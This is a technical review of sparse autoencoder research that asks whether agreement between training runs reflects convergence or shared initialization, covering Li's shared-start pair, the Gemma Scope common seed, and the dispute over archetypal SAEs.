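If the two runs moved the atom in unrelated directions, $\cos(u,v)$ is near zero in a high-dimensional space, and the cosine between the final atoms is about $c_Ac_B$. Two atoms can therefore pass a threshold of 0.7 even if the runs learned nothing in common, as long as each atom is still within about 33 degrees of its start (a cosine of 0.84). For a threshold of 0.9, each must be within about 18 degrees.

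The formula can also show when two runs have learned something similar. Suppose both final atoms have a cosine of 0.8 with the starting atom and 0.9 with each other. If the runs had moved the atom in unrelated directions, the expected cosine between the final atoms would be only 0.64. Solving for the remaining term gives $\cos(u,v)=(0.90-0.64)/0.36\approx0.72$, so both runs moved the atom in similar new directions. This calculation needs only the trained weights and the starting weights, which most training code could easily save.

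### One pair of runs with the same start

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Li trained eight runs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents, $k=32$ and about 200 million activations. Six runs had different initialization seeds. The other two shared their starting weights but saw the training data in different orders.

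Li measured overlap at layer 3 as the share of atoms whose nearest neighbour in the other run had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. The measure sensibly excludes latents that never fired during training, since these dead latents could match their counterparts in the other run perfectly.

Average overlap among the 15 pairs of runs with different seeds rose during training to 0.198. The pair with a shared start had identical dictionaries before training, so its overlap must have begun at 1. It then fell to 0.300.

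The pair with the same starting weights had about one and a half times as much overlap as pairs with independent starts, a much smaller advantage than one might have expected. The two runs differed only in data order, yet 70% of the atoms had no close counterpart. The threshold is strict, and many of those atoms might still match at 0.7, but the dictionaries were far from identical.

The difference of about 0.10 is not a clean measure of memory. Li describes the six other runs as differing in initialization, so they presumably shared one data order. If so, the difference compares the effect of changing the starting weights with that of changing the data order, and changing the weights reduced agreement more. Isolating memory would then also require a pair of runs with independent starting weights and different data orders, trained with the same settings. If the six runs also had different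 data orders, the difference would correspond to the gap in the model above.

There is also only one shared-start pair, so we don't know how much its overlap would vary with different starting weights. I doubt that chance explains the whole difference, because Li's runs were very consistent on another measure, which scores how well one run's latents could replace another's. The average score for each of the six seeds was between 0.220 and 0.222, while the shared-start pair scored 0.35. A few more pairs would still be needed to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

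Overlap also depends on width. SAEs with 2,048 latents and $k=25$ reached an overlap of 0.307 between seeds after about 101 million activations. This is slightly above the wide pair's 0.300, even though the narrow runs had independent starts and half the training. An overlap of 0.3 therefore does not by itself show that two runs shared a start.

Li also trained both sizes of SAE for many passes over a sample of only 12,288 distinct activations. Overlap between seeds was almost zero, at 0.0037% and 0.34%. These SAEs had plenty of training but little variety in their data, and the wider one had more latents than there were distinct activations. Varied data therefore seem necessary for independent runs to agree at this threshold. Li does not report a shared-start pair trained on the same small sample, which would be useful because any overlap beyond that between seeds would come from the shared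 start.

### Matching single latents or combinations of latents

Li's main topic is attribution graphs, which estimate how a change in one latent at layer 3 affects each latent at layer 4. The score of 0.35 measures how well one run's graph can be rebuilt from another run's, with 1 meaning a perfect reconstruction. One method replaced each latent with a single counterpart, and the other replaced its atom or encoder vector with a weighted sum of up to 32 vectors from the other run.

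| Method and part of the graph | Different seeds | Shared start |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching, whole graph | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Weighted sums, whole graph | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Weighted sums, latents active in the first run | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Starting runs from the same weights made a large difference to agreement when each latent had to have its own counterpart. The difference was smaller when Li allowed combinations of latents, and there was none for the latents that were active in the first run. This fits the idea that the starting weights affect which individual directions a run learns much more than what those directions can represent together.

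A sum of 32 vectors is flexible, so part of these scores could come from fitting alone. Li checked this by randomly rotating the second run's vectors, which lowered the whole-graph score from 0.57 to 0.13. Random choices of the same number of vectors scored below 0.003. Most of the original whole-graph score therefore depends on a real correspondence between the runs. Li gives the rotation result only for the whole graph, and flexibility might contribute more to the score of 0.85.

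The shared start also seems to have helped encoder vectors more than atoms. In the shared-start pair, 30% of the layer-3 atoms each had a single vector in the other run close enough to replace it, compared with 20% for runs with different seeds. For encoder vectors at layer 4, the figures were 26% and 12%. The comparison is only suggestive because the layers differ, but it shows that a study comparing only atoms could underestimate the effect of a shared start.

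### The common seed in Gemma Scope

Researchers can also compare SAEs that started from the same weights without having planned to. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, taken from the public Gemma Scope collection, and reported good matches. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had used the same random seed, and they concluded that the cross-layer matches likely depend on the shared seed.

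Two SAEs with the same shape, initialization method and seed start with the same dictionary. If they are trained on adjacent layers of the residual stream, their inputs are also similar, so a latent that starts in the same direction in both SAEs could well end up in a similar direction in both.

But we would also expect good matches between adjacent layers if the layers share features. The residual stream carries information forward, and a direction that represents something at one layer often still represents it at the next. Both explanations could be true of the same latents.

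Paulo and Belrose did not test their suggestion, and their information about the seed comes from personal communication. The suggestion is credible because they found that SAEs trained on the same layer from different initial weights shared far fewer latents than one might hope. A direct test would retrain the SAE for one layer with a new seed and repeat the matching. None of the studies discussed here reports this test or a reply from Balagansky and colleagues.

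Gerasimov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In GPT-2, they found that latents with a match at the next layer were mostly stable ones, which reappear in almost every run whatever the starting weights. If cross-layer matches came mainly from a common start, I would expect them to include many unstable latents, whose directions depend on the starting weights. The result suggests that much of the similarity between layers is real. However, it comes from a different base model, so it doesn't show how many of the Gemma matches would survive a change of seed.

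The same doubt applies to comparisons within one layer. SAEs in the collection that differ only in sparsity may have started with identical dictionaries. If so, their agreement cannot show that the atoms are independent of initialization.

### Starts taken from earlier dictionaries

A starting dictionary can also come from SAEs that someone has already trained. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to build a more stable SAE in this way:

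1. Collect the atoms of several independently started SAEs.
2. Go through them in order and keep an atom only if its cosine with every atom kept so far is below 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each remaining atom reappears across the source runs.
4. Use the 16,384 atoms that reappear most often as the starting dictionary of a new SAE.
5. Train the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

For comparison, they also built SAEs from the least reproducible atoms and from random atoms in the pool. The SAE built from the most reproducible atoms explained nearly as much of the variance in the activations as a standard SAE. The one built from the least reproducible atoms did worse than even a randomly initialized SAE with the same brief training. On SAEBench, the SAE built from the most reproducible atoms scored slightly higher than a standard SAE on two measures and slightly lower on two others.

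A dictionary made mostly of reproducible atoms can therefore reconstruct activations well, although earlier changes to the architecture or the loss that made runs more stable had usually worsened reconstruction. So ordinary training can leave a run with many unstable atoms even though a more stable dictionary of the same size would reconstruct activations about as well.

The stability of the final SAE comes largely from its starting atoms, though. Gerasimov and colleagues selected those atoms for stability, then trained on only 2 million tokens, 0.2% of the billion they used for their ordinary runs, so the dictionary had little opportunity to change. In the simple model, if a billion tokens would erase 86% of the squared initial difference along some direction, 2 million would erase about 0.4% of it.

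In one example, every selected atom began with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some had fallen below that by the end of training. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. That seems reasonable, since the loss rewards reconstruction but not reproducibility. Some atoms may also have still been adjusting to their new neighbours when training stopped. Training the same SAE for a billion tokens would show whether the drift continues.

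This experiment measures whether the new SAE's atoms appear in ordinary runs. It does not compare two pooled SAEs. If both came from the same pool, they would share a starting point, and their agreement would mean little. With 96 trained runs available, one could split them into two sets of 48, build a pool from each set, and train an SAE from each pool for the full budget. The two starting dictionaries would share no source runs, so their similarity before training would show how reproducible the pooling is, and any increase in similarity during training would be convergence.

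A simpler method is to fine-tune copies of one trained parent SAE on different data or for different purposes. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) suggests something close to this for "end-to-end" SAEs, which train on the base model's final predictions. One version also tries to preserve the activations at later layers. Its atoms resembled those of standard SAEs, so Braun and colleagues expect that starting from a standard SAE would work well and save training time.

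Starting every run from the same weights might well work, but it would remove the evidence that motivated the idea. That evidence came from comparing atoms across SAEs trained with different losses. An SAE fine-tuned from an existing one would resemble the original whether or not its loss favoured the same atoms, and two SAEs fine-tuned from the same original would also resemble each other. None of the studies discussed here measures agreement between two such SAEs.

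The earlier baseline applies directly to siblings, with the parent's atom as $s$. If two siblings' atoms have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with the parent's, unrelated changes would leave them with a cosine of about 0.86 to each other. Only a clearly higher value would show that both siblings had learned something in common since they separated. Differences between siblings are easier to use because they must have arisen during fine-tuning, and the latents keep their indices, so a researcher can see directly which ones changed.

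### What the runs share in each study

The table lists what the runs in the main studies of agreement had in common. "Independent" means each run used a fresh random draw.

| Study | Starting weights | Data sample | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Independent | Different | Different |
| Paulo and Belrose | Independent | Same | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Independent | Same | Same |
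| Gerasimov and colleagues | Independent | Same | Same |
| Lim and colleagues | Independent | Same | Same |
| Li, six seeds | Independent | Presumably same | Presumably same |
| Li, one pair | Shared | Same | Different |
| *Archetypal SAE* (2025) | Shared dictionary | Same dataset | Different |

The last row covers archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues started from a shared set of k-means centroids. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish the stability that a shared start can produce from stabilization, which requires runs with different starts to approach each other during training. Only stabilization counts as convergence in this report.

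Braun and colleagues' runs had the least in common. The seed set both the starting weights and the choice of training samples, so the runs shared only the base model, the text collection and the training settings. The SAEs were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 46,080 latents, trained on GPT-2 small at the start of layer 6. Two seeds produced similar atoms for standard SAEs and for the end-to-end version that also preserved later activations.

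Most of the studies in the table held the data order fixed. A shared order may make runs easier to match, as Lim and colleagues suspect, but it cannot be necessary for agreement if Braun and colleagues found agreement without one. However, Braun and colleagues compared only two seeds and used an L1 penalty, which usually gives more agreement than TopK. None of the studies in the table tested TopK SAEs with both independent starts and different data orders.

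The end-to-end SAEs that trained only on final predictions were quite different from one seed to the next. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the many sets of atoms that can lead to the same predictions. These SAEs had the same base model and the same rule for drawing starting weights as the standard SAEs, but their loss constrained the atoms less tightly. The effect of a random start on agreement therefore depends on how much freedom the loss leaves.

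The studies in the table cannot be combined into one estimate of how much a trained SAE depends on its starting weights, because they vary different things. Most vary only the starting weights, two vary the data order with some form of shared start, and one varies everything. They also differ in base model, loss and threshold. Filling in the three informative cases of the earlier two-by-two table for one SAE would take a modest number of runs: several with different starts and the same order, several with the same start and different orders, and several with different starts and different orders.

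### Comparing latents by index

Runs that share a start begin with their latents in the same order, so researchers can also check whether latent $i$ in one run is still the best match for latent $i$ in the other. Together with the distance each atom has moved, this check distinguishes several outcomes.

| Best match of latent $i$ in the other run | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Latent $i$, with both atoms near their start | The agreement is mostly inherited |
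| Latent $i$, with both atoms far from their start | Training moved both in a similar way |
| A different latent | Both runs learned the direction from different starting atoms |
| No latent above the threshold | The change in order or data affected what the runs learned |

The third outcome is especially informative because two different latents usually start almost perpendicular. If latent 17 of one run ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as latent 902 of the other, their agreement can't be left over from a common starting atom. Two runs with a shared start can therefore still contain evidence of convergence, but finding it requires tracking the indices.

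The second outcome is more ambiguous. The data clearly had an effect, because both atoms moved far from their shared starting point to the same direction. But the starting weights may have determined which latent learned that direction, or may have led both runs to one of several directions that would have reduced the loss equally well. Only runs from other starting weights can show whether they also find that direction.

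If the latents of two runs were matched one-to-one at random, each of the $m$ latents would have a $1/m$ chance of being matched to the latent with the same index. On average, only one latent would keep its index, whatever the value of $m$. If thousands do, the shared starting weights must have had an effect.

Because the Gemma Scope weights are public, it is easy to test whether the common seed affected which latent learned each direction. One could match the SAEs on adjacent layers again and count how many matched latents have the same index. A count near one would suggest that the common seed made little difference, or that it did not produce identical starting dictionaries. A count in the thousands would confirm that the starting weights influenced which latent learned each direction. It would not show that the matches themselves depend on the seed, because other latents might have learned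 the same directions with a new seed. Testing that would still require the rerun.

### Branching from a common checkpoint

Runs can also share the first part of training and then separate. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks partway, copied them, and continued training the copies with different random data orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. If the error stays low along the whole line, the copies have ended in the same low-loss region. Copies of standard image classifiers did this when they were made after a certain point early in training.

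The same procedure would show when an SAE's dictionary becomes settled. A researcher could save one run before training and after, say, 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, then train two copies from each point with the data in different orders. The two copies made before training are an ordinary shared-start pair like Li's. If later pairs agree much more, the starting weights alone did not settle the dictionary, and the early batches had a large effect on it.

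Every copy should train for the same number of tokens after the branch. Otherwise, later copies would agree more simply because they had less training left to diverge. The learning rate can also distort the comparison, because many schedules lower it toward the end of training, and the weights of late copies would then change less for that reason alone.

Measuring the loss along the straight line between two copies can suggest whether they are in the same valley, which cosines cannot. This only works if the latents are in the same order. In the earlier example with two features along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where only the stronger latent may fire, two runs can learn the features in opposite orders and both have a loss of zero. Halfway between them, every encoder vector and atom is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The input $(1,0)$ then gives a coefficient of ½ and an output of $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, with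 a squared error of 0.625. The total for both features is 1.25, which is worse than the loss of 1 for the bad solution with a dead latent. This high loss suggests that the runs are in different valleys, even though they found the same dictionary.

Copies trained from a late checkpoint should mostly keep their latents at the same indices, but copies from an earlier checkpoint might need their latents matched first. If the loss stays low along the line between two copies' weights, their remaining differences lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and longer training may or may not reduce them. If the loss rises in between, the copies have probably settled in separate minima, and more training is unlikely to bring them together.

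## Archetypal autoencoders: stability from the constraint or from shared centroids

An archetypal SAE builds every atom from a fixed set of data points, which is meant to leave separate runs less freedom to learn different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, matched atoms from separate runs have an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal runs also started from the same dictionary, and Brzozowski and Chung argue that this shared start explains the agreement better than the constraint does.

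### Atoms as weighted averages of centroids

The method first runs k-means on the activations and then keeps the centroids fixed. If the centroids are the rows of a matrix $C$, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert_2\le\delta,$$

where row $i$ of $D$ is atom $i$. Row $i$ of $W$ gives the weights with which atom $i$ averages the centroids, and $\Lambda_i$ is a correction of length at most $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder. With $\delta=0$, every atom stays inside the convex hull of the centroids, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The relaxed version has a positive $\delta$, so its atoms can move slightly outside the hull.

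Before training, $W$ is the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ is zero, so each atom equals the centroid with the same index. The experiments in *Archetypal SAE* used 32,000 centroids computed from the whole dataset. A dictionary of 2,000 atoms therefore starts as the first 2,000 centroids, and training can mix in the other 30,000. Runs that use the same centroids start with identical dictionaries. Their encoder weights can still differ because each run draws its own, but the stability score compares only atoms.

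### The case for the constraint

In *Archetypal SAEs*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) attribute the stability to geometry. An ordinary atom can drift to a direction unrelated to the data, where small differences between runs may send it almost anywhere, but an archetypal atom can't because it has to remain an average of data points. Their main comparison used DinoV2 activations, with 2,000 atoms and 90% of the coefficients at zero. They measured stability over four runs with the same data but different seeds.

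| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| L1 SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older way of learning a dictionary. Only the archetypal SAE combines their stability with the reconstruction quality of a TopK SAE. But semi-NMF is just as stable as the archetypal SAE without confining its atoms to the convex hull of the data, so a stability score above 0.9 doesn't require the hull constraint.

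*Archetypal SAE* also offers two theoretical arguments. One splits the gradient of an ordinary dictionary into a part that pulls atoms toward the data and a part that depends on the current atoms, and therefore on the seed. The second part could push atoms away from the data. But an archetypal SAE computes the gradient for $W$ by multiplying the same gradient by the centroids, so both parts remain.

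The other argument is a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. If they come from data matrices $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert D-D'\rVert_F \le \sqrt m\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt m\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F,\lVert A'\rVert_F\big).$$

With identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the second term remains and is very large. For 250 million activations of length one, $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is about 15,800. Two dictionaries with unit-length atoms differ by at most $2\sqrt m$, which happens when every atom points the opposite way. Any two such dictionaries satisfy the bound, whether or not they are archetypal, so the bound gives no reason to expect agreement.

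The constraint may also restrict atoms less than it seems to. For example, three centroids at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ average to zero. None of them points along $(0,-1)$, but averaging the first and third produces the atom $(0,-\tfrac12)$, which does. The SAE can make up for the shorter atom by doubling its coefficient.

The same is true in any number of dimensions if the activations have a mean of zero and the centroids span the space. The hull then contains a small ball around the origin, so it includes a short vector in every direction. We can shrink all the atoms of a TopK SAE by one factor until they fit inside the hull, and enlarging the encoder outputs by the same factor keeps the reconstructions unchanged. Every ordinary TopK SAE on centred data therefore has an exact archetypal equivalent.

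So on centred data the constraint can't rule out any of the different dictionaries that ordinary runs learn, though it could still increase agreement by changing the path of training. On uncentred data the hull may lie entirely to one side of the origin, in which case the constraint does exclude some directions. But it does this largely by forcing atoms to include part of the activation mean, which raises the cosine similarity between them whether or not they represent the same features.

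### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung call agreement between the final dictionaries "stability". They use "stabilization" only for runs whose dictionaries started out different and became similar during training, which is much better evidence that the data favour a particular dictionary.

Brzozowski and Chung followed pairs of runs through 50 million tokens of layer-6 activations from Pythia-160M to look for stabilization. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms and $k=20$, and the archetypal ones also used $\delta=1$ and 4,096 centroids. The distance in the table is $1-\mathrm{MMCS}$. The first starting value comes from the chance calculation for random directions, and the others come from the experiment.

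| Type of SAE | Starting dictionaries | Distance at start | Distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random, different in each run | About 0.87 | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal TopK | Random, different in each run | About 0.88 | About 0.35 |
| Archetypal TopK | Same centroids in both runs | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary runs clearly stabilized. The archetypal runs with random starts also moved toward each other, but they ended twice as far apart. Brzozowski and Chung describe the archetypal runs as converging roughly half as fast, which is about right if the distances shrink exponentially, since $\ln(0.88/0.35)\approx0.92$ for the archetypal runs and $\ln(0.87/0.17)\approx1.63$ for the ordinary ones. The archetypal runs were slower despite having an advantage, since both averaged the same centroids and differed only in their starting weights and corrections.

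The third pair shows no stabilization because its distance was already zero before training. We therefore can't use it to tell whether the constraint would bring separate runs together.

The random archetypal start may have been a poor one, though. Suppose each run drew its 4,096 weights per atom independently from a uniform distribution and then scaled them to sum to one. Averaging the centred centroids with these weights mostly cancels them out, leaving a vector that is, by a rough calculation, only about 2% as long as one centroid. The random correction could then largely determine the atom's direction. The starting distance of 0.88 is consistent with this, since unrelated directions would give almost exactly that value.

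If so, the archetypal runs began with almost none of the information in their centroids, and they may have converged slowly partly because training had to recover it. The experiment is still evidence against a strong stabilizing effect, because a strong effect should have appeared within 50 million tokens. It is weaker evidence that the constraint slows convergence in general. Longer training might also change the ranking of the two methods, as Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge.

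### Shared centroids without the constraint

In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting centroids as an archetypal one. They started with the public example notebook for archetypal SAEs, which uses DinoV2 activations from images of a single class, rabbits. They then repeated the test on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with WikiText-103 text. They centred the activations and trained for 20 epochs. $H$ is the Hungarian distance between two runs, and $R^2$ is the share of variance the SAE explains.

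| Type of SAE and start | $H$, vision | $R^2$, vision | $H$, language | $R^2$, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

They also trained an archetypal SAE with the hull constraint switched off, and its results matched the last row exactly. This isn't independent confirmation, because switching off the constraint froze $W$ and let $\Lambda$ move freely from the centroids, which makes the SAE an ordinary TopK SAE written differently.

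In vision, starting ordinary SAEs from shared centroids removed 84% of the distance between random-start runs, since $(0.433-0.068)/0.433\approx0.84$. In language, it removed 44%. The archetypal SAE, which started from the same dictionary but added the constraint, removed only 44% in vision and 15% in language. So the constraint was not needed for the extra agreement, and in both settings the runs agreed less with it than without it.

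These percentages don't measure how much of a dictionary the data determine. The shared-centroid runs began at a distance of zero, so their low final distance may mean only that 20 epochs were too few to remove the effect of starting from the same point.

Random-start runs also ended much closer together in language than in vision, so a shared start had less disagreement to remove in language. The vision runs used a single image class, which offers little variety, and Li's runs on a very small sample showed that independent starts can fail to agree when the data are too uniform. A shared start can help more in that situation, which may be why the reduction was so large in vision. Each distance comes from one pair of runs, so it is unknown how much these percentages would vary between pairs.

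The reconstruction scores weakly suggest that the shared-centroid runs stayed close to their start. In language, they left 8.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.3% for random-start runs. If training had fully replaced the coarse centroids, the two sets of runs would probably have reconstructed about equally well. But the gap is small, and Brzozowski and Chung don't report how far individual atoms moved.

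The archetypal SAE did much worse in language, leaving 24.2% unexplained. Training more likely failed to find a good solution than the constraint ruled one out. Brzozowski and Chung point out that a constraint can only reduce what an SAE can reconstruct, unless it suits the data well. But they centred the activations, so if the centroids spanned the space, some archetypal SAE could reconstruct the activations exactly as well as the ordinary one.

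### An earlier dispute about initialization

Kobak and Linderman (2019), in *UMAP does not preserve global structure any better than t-SNE*, examined a similar claim about two methods for mapping high-dimensional data into two dimensions. Becht and colleagues had argued that UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of the data better than t-SNE, but they started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from positions computed from the data. When Kobak and Linderman gave both methods the same kind of start, the two did equally badly from random positions and equally well from informative ones. An informative start does improve the maps. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* even argues that a random start is the more artificial choice, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the seed. This defence is weaker for SAEs. Researchers can compare a map with the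 original data, but agreement between SAE runs is itself supposed to be a check on the dictionary, and a shared start weakens that check.

Kobak and Linderman compared all four combinations of method and initialization, but neither of Brzozowski and Chung's experiments does so alone. Their trajectories leave out ordinary TopK SAEs initialized from shared centroids, and their endpoint comparison leaves out archetypal SAEs initialized randomly. Together the two experiments cover all four combinations, but they use different text, training lengths and distance measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

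### Discrepancies in the results

In one experiment, the distance between archetypal runs with shared centroids stayed at zero for 50 million tokens, but in the other, on the same layer of the same model, the runs ended 0.170 apart. These results are hard to reconcile. The experiments used different matching rules, but Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with both rules, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

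Perhaps the two runs in the trajectory experiment also shared their encoder weights and data order. The second run would then repeat the first, and the distance would be zero for any kind of SAE. For the endpoint experiment, Brzozowski and Chung say they fixed the random seed before each run so differences between conditions would not come from the encoder weights. They don't say whether both runs in a pair had the same seed. Something must have differed between those runs, because numerical noise alone is unlikely to produce distances as large as 0.243.

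The interpretation of this result depends on what differed between the runs. If only the data order changed, the test resembles Li's shared-start pair. If the encoder weights changed too, latent 17 would initially have the same atom in both runs but fire on different inputs. Training would then push the two copies of the atom in different directions from the first step, and a final distance of 0.068 would be more surprising.

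The trajectory may also be flat because $W$ barely moved. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the correction's length limit keeps two runs within $2\delta$ of each other. That is true only if both runs have the same $W$, since changing $W$ can move an atom anywhere in the hull. The short pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE* would leave $W$ at its starting value if run as printed, because it computes the weights in a block where PyTorch doesn't track gradients. The fuller code in the appendix does train $W$. Pseudocode is often only a sketch, so the difference is weak evidence about which version produced the published results.

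If $W$ stayed fixed, then with a centroid of length 10 and $\delta=1$, an atom could turn by at most 5.7 degrees from its start. The cosine distance between two runs could then not exceed about 0.02, whatever they learned. The endpoint distances of 0.170 and 0.243 suggest that $W$ moved in that experiment, unless the centroids were short compared with $\delta$.

Brzozowski and Chung also reproduced the instability of TopK SAEs well, but not the full stability of archetypal ones. The original archetypal stability of 0.927 corresponds to a Hungarian distance of 0.073 if matched atoms point the same way, but their archetypal runs on DinoV2 ended 0.243 apart. Their ordinary random-start runs ended 0.433 apart, compared with 0.458 in the original. Their ordinary TopK SAE with shared centroids came nearest to the original archetypal figure, at 0.068.

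The amount of data could explain the difference, since *Archetypal SAE* used about 1.28 million images from all ImageNet classes. Preprocessing may also have contributed. The paper describes standardising the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library, and an activation mean left in the data would have raised the cosines. Preprocessing probably isn't the main reason, though, because a mean as large as the one they measured in DinoV2 centroids would reduce a distance of 0.243 only to about 0.17.

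The number of centroids also differed in at least one experiment. The original SAEs used 32,000, which Fel and colleagues chose because it gave reconstruction comparable to an unconstrained SAE. The critique's trajectory experiment used 4,096, the same as the number of atoms. More centroids would give training more ways to build each atom, so the critique may have tested the constraint under less favourable conditions. This matters for the claim that the constraint slows convergence, but the original experiments still had a shared start.

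Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the critique, and there seem to be no independent replications. Gerasimov and colleagues cite archetypal SAEs as a way to reduce instability, but none of the five SAE types they tested is archetypal. The evidence against the stability claim so far covers one image class and one layer of one language model, with settings taken from the reference code.

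Archetypal SAEs may still have other advantages. In one benchmark, *Archetypal SAE* combined pictures of four objects into single images and tested whether individual latents could identify each object. On DinoV2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had an average accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means, so the centroids alone don't account for the improvement. But the benchmark didn't include a TopK SAE initialized from centroids, so it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the constraint or the initialization. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has benefits beyond stability.

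### Separating the effect of centroids from the effect of sharing them

The critique's endpoint comparison simultaneously changes whether the starting atoms come from the data and whether both runs start with the same atoms. The distances for ordinary TopK SAEs cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| Starting atoms | Different in each run | Same in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.433 vision, 0.200 language | Not measured |
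| Centroids | Not measured | 0.068 vision, 0.112 language |

Write $H_{\text{separate}}$ for the missing distance between runs that each compute their own centroids. The total reduction then splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{random}}-H_{\text{shared}} = \underbrace{(H_{\text{random}}-H_{\text{separate}})}_{\text{using centroids}} + \underbrace{(H_{\text{separate}}-H_{\text{shared}})}_{\text{sharing them}}.$$

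In vision the total reduction is 0.365. If runs with separate centroids ended 0.40 apart, sharing centroids would account for 91% of it. If they ended 0.10 apart, using centroids at all would account for 91% and sharing them for only 9%. The published results are compatible with both.

Under the second possibility, the agreement would still come from initialization, but it would not be an artifact, because k-means would be leading independent runs to similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids help because they lie near dense regions of the data, so atoms move less during training and the order of the batches matters less. That explanation depends on where the centroids are as well as on the runs sharing them. Starting both runs from the same random atoms would test it, since those atoms would be shared but have no special relation to the data.

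*Archetypal SAE* comes close to the missing condition in one test, where it mentions a similar trend in stability when 5% or 10% of the dataset changes between runs. If each run had recomputed its centroids on the changed data, the archetypal dictionaries would not have started out identical. But the paper gives no separate stability figures for archetypal SAEs in that test, and datasets that are at least 90% the same might produce very similar centroids anyway.

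A full test would give each run its own centroids and train both ordinary and archetypal SAEs from them. Any extra agreement among the archetypal runs, compared with the ordinary ones, would be due to the constraint. If both kinds agreed more than runs started at random, that improvement would be due to the centroids.

Another version would take less compute because it needs only one set of 32,000 centroids. Each run could start from its own random choice of 2,000 instead of the first 2,000. Two such choices would share about 125 centroids on average, or 6% of the dictionary, so the runs would begin with mostly different atoms that still came from the data. However, the archetypal runs would still average the same 32,000 centroids, so any convergence between them could depend on that common set.
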